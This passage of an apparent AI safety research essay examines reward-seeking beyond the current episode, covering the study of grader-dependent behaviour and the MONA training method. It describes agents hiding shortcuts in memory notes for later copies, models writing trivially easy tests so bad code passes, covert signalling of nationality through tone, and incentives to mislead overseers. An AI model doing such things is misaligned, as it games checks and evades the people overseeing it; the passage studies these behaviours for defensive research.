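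In agents with a memory, the similarity between the two motives could also make it easier for notes to turn one into the other. For example, an agent might write that a shortcut should stay secret so that future attempts can use it. A later copy could read this and start protecting the shortcut too. If the weights are frozen, no training step penalizes the copy for giving up current reward. Monitoring what copies pass to each other could catch such a note, provided it states its purpose openly.

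### Tests on language models

LaMer's lower first-attempt scores in MineSweeper and WebShop fit the idea that cross-episode credit makes a language model give up early reward to do better in later attempts, although the scores were not lower with Llama. But a habit of exploring early would produce the same pattern. A more informative test would be to tell the trained model that its memory will disappear after the current episode. The model should then explore less if it was exploring for later reward, but would probably continue if it was exploring out of habit.

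Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. They then measured

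grader gap = rate(f when the grader prefers f) − rate(f when the grader prefers the opposite),

where f is the coding style and the other authority always disagrees with the grader. If the two copies used the style in 70% and 40% of their programs, for example, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

The gap tended to grow over a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than it had early on. To check the method, the team tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Its gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

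This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward. It does not show whether the model seeks reward beyond the current episode, because on-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers would both follow the grader in these tasks. The team's definition also includes models that seek reward only as a means to another goal.

The same method could be adapted to measure the model's horizon. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that the method could be used to study other tendencies. One copy of the model could learn from documents that its notes reach later episodes, while another copy learns that developers delete them. Both would then choose whether to give up 0.3 of reward now to write a note worth 0.6 later. If only the first copy wrote the note, its behaviour would depend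 on the expected benefit. The experiment would also need a version in which the user has not asked for help with later episodes, since otherwise the model might just be following instructions.

### What MONA can and cannot prevent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method that removes the incentive to set up later rewards. They studied steps within one episode, not separate episodes. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action a in state s to maximize

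r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a).

Farquhar and colleagues describe an objective with two terms, the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to, and rewards from later steps don't affect the update. They prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does.

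In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which made even a bad program look successful. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. In another experiment, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the application based on the rewritten text. Using nationality would have raised its reward. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, while the MONA agent did not.

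The same principle could apply across episodes. In the website example, training would ignore the 0.6 from the next episode, but an overseer who thought the exploration worthwhile could add more than 0.3 in approval. The agent would then explore because the overseer judged it useful. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this extension.

The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision a frozen model made from the summary, the agent again learned to signal nationality. Methods that reward a note for improving the next attempt, such as experience-handoff reinforcement learning, rely on a similar signal, so they could reward a note that tells the agent where to find the answer key.

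MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model might still have a long-range goal from its earlier training, or because such a goal was simpler to learn. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step shortcuts, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the value of its current action. It has no effect on a frozen model when only the model's notes or prompts change. It can also make an agent less capable, because the agent won't learn a useful long-term strategy if the overseer can't see why it would work.
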